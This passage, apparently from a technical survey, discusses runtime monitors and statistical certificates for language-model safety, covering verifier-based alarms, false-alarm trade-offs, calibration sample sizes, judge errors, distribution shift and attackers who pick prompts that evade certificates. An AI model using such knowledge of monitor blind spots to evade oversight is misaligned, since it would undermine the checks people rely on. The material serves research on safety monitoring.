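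Cao and colleagues' method needs only the value of B after every step, though they did not test it on a language model. A program could calculate B for a barrier on hidden states, such as the one in BarrierSteer. But at a false-alarm rate of 5% per episode, a million episodes a day could produce 50,000 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5% would raise the threshold from 20 to 20 million, which would make real problems harder to detect.

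### Monitors for generated text

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that don't need a barrier. A second model, the verifier, rates the text after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the rating falls below a threshold. The threshold is the highest value that keeps false alarms on a set of safe examples below a target. Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple method with two versions of a sequential test that, like the barrier monitor, accumulates evidence from step to step.

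On mathematical problems, where an unsafe text means a wrong solution, the sequential tests detected more errors than the simple monitors, but later. The simple monitors raised the alarm about halfway through the solution on average, too late for anything the user had already read. They kept false alarms within the target, while one sequential test exceeded the target at the strictest settings for one model.

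The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. The simple monitors detected nearly all the harmful answers in a collection that had a specially trained verifier. Their detection rate stayed below 80% on conversations between human attackers and a language model, where the verifier was the general-purpose Llama Guard. Using the model's own token probabilities instead of a verifier takes almost no extra computation but works much less well. At a target false-alarm rate of 30%, this method detected about half of the wrong mathematical solutions, compared with more than 90% for the verifier.

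When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a violation, and the monitor detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe texts. Out of 100,000 texts, it correctly flags 80, wrongly flags 4,995, and misses 20 violations.

One can calibrate the threshold to limit missed violations instead, but then nothing limits the false alarms. This calibration also requires examples of violations, and the 3/N rule applies again. Confirming with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of violations takes about 300 violations with no misses. If a model produces one violation in a million texts, collecting that many from ordinary use would take about 300 million texts. Developers can provoke violations to save time, but these may be easier or harder to detect than those that occur in ordinary use.

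### What more sampling cannot fix

Every method here relies on a judge, such as a list of forbidden words, a classifier or another language model, to decide what counts as a violation. If the judge misses a random 20% of violations, a test of N episodes with no flagged violations gives an upper limit on the risk of about 3.75/N instead of 3/N, and a larger sample can compensate. If the judge always misses one kind of violation, a larger sample can't compensate. False alarms limit how low a risk the test can confirm. With a judge that wrongly flags one safe episode in 1,000, a perfectly safe model would get through 3,000 episodes without a flag only 5% of the time. Confirming a risk below 0.1% would therefore usually require people to review the flagged episodes. Exact calculations also depend on the judge, since BEAVER's bounds are certain only about the judge's verdicts.

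The statistical certificates, including the one from C-SafeGen, also require that future prompts resemble the ones in the test. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the average risk can grow at most tenfold, so a limit of 1% becomes 10%. The certificates give no limit for prompts that could not have occurred in the test. Davidov and colleagues suggest recalibrating as users' behaviour changes, but each recalibration needs new labelled data, and the old limit may be wrong until it is finished.

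Some users change their prompts because a previous attempt failed. Wang and colleagues include a form of this in their random procedure, but an attacker can follow a different procedure. BEAVER's bounds do not depend on how often a prompt occurs, yet each covers only one prompt, and the attacker can choose another. Even if one prompt in 200 fails every time, a test of 300 episodes has a 22% chance of missing all of these prompts, so a clean result does not rule them out. An attacker who finds one of them can use it repeatedly.
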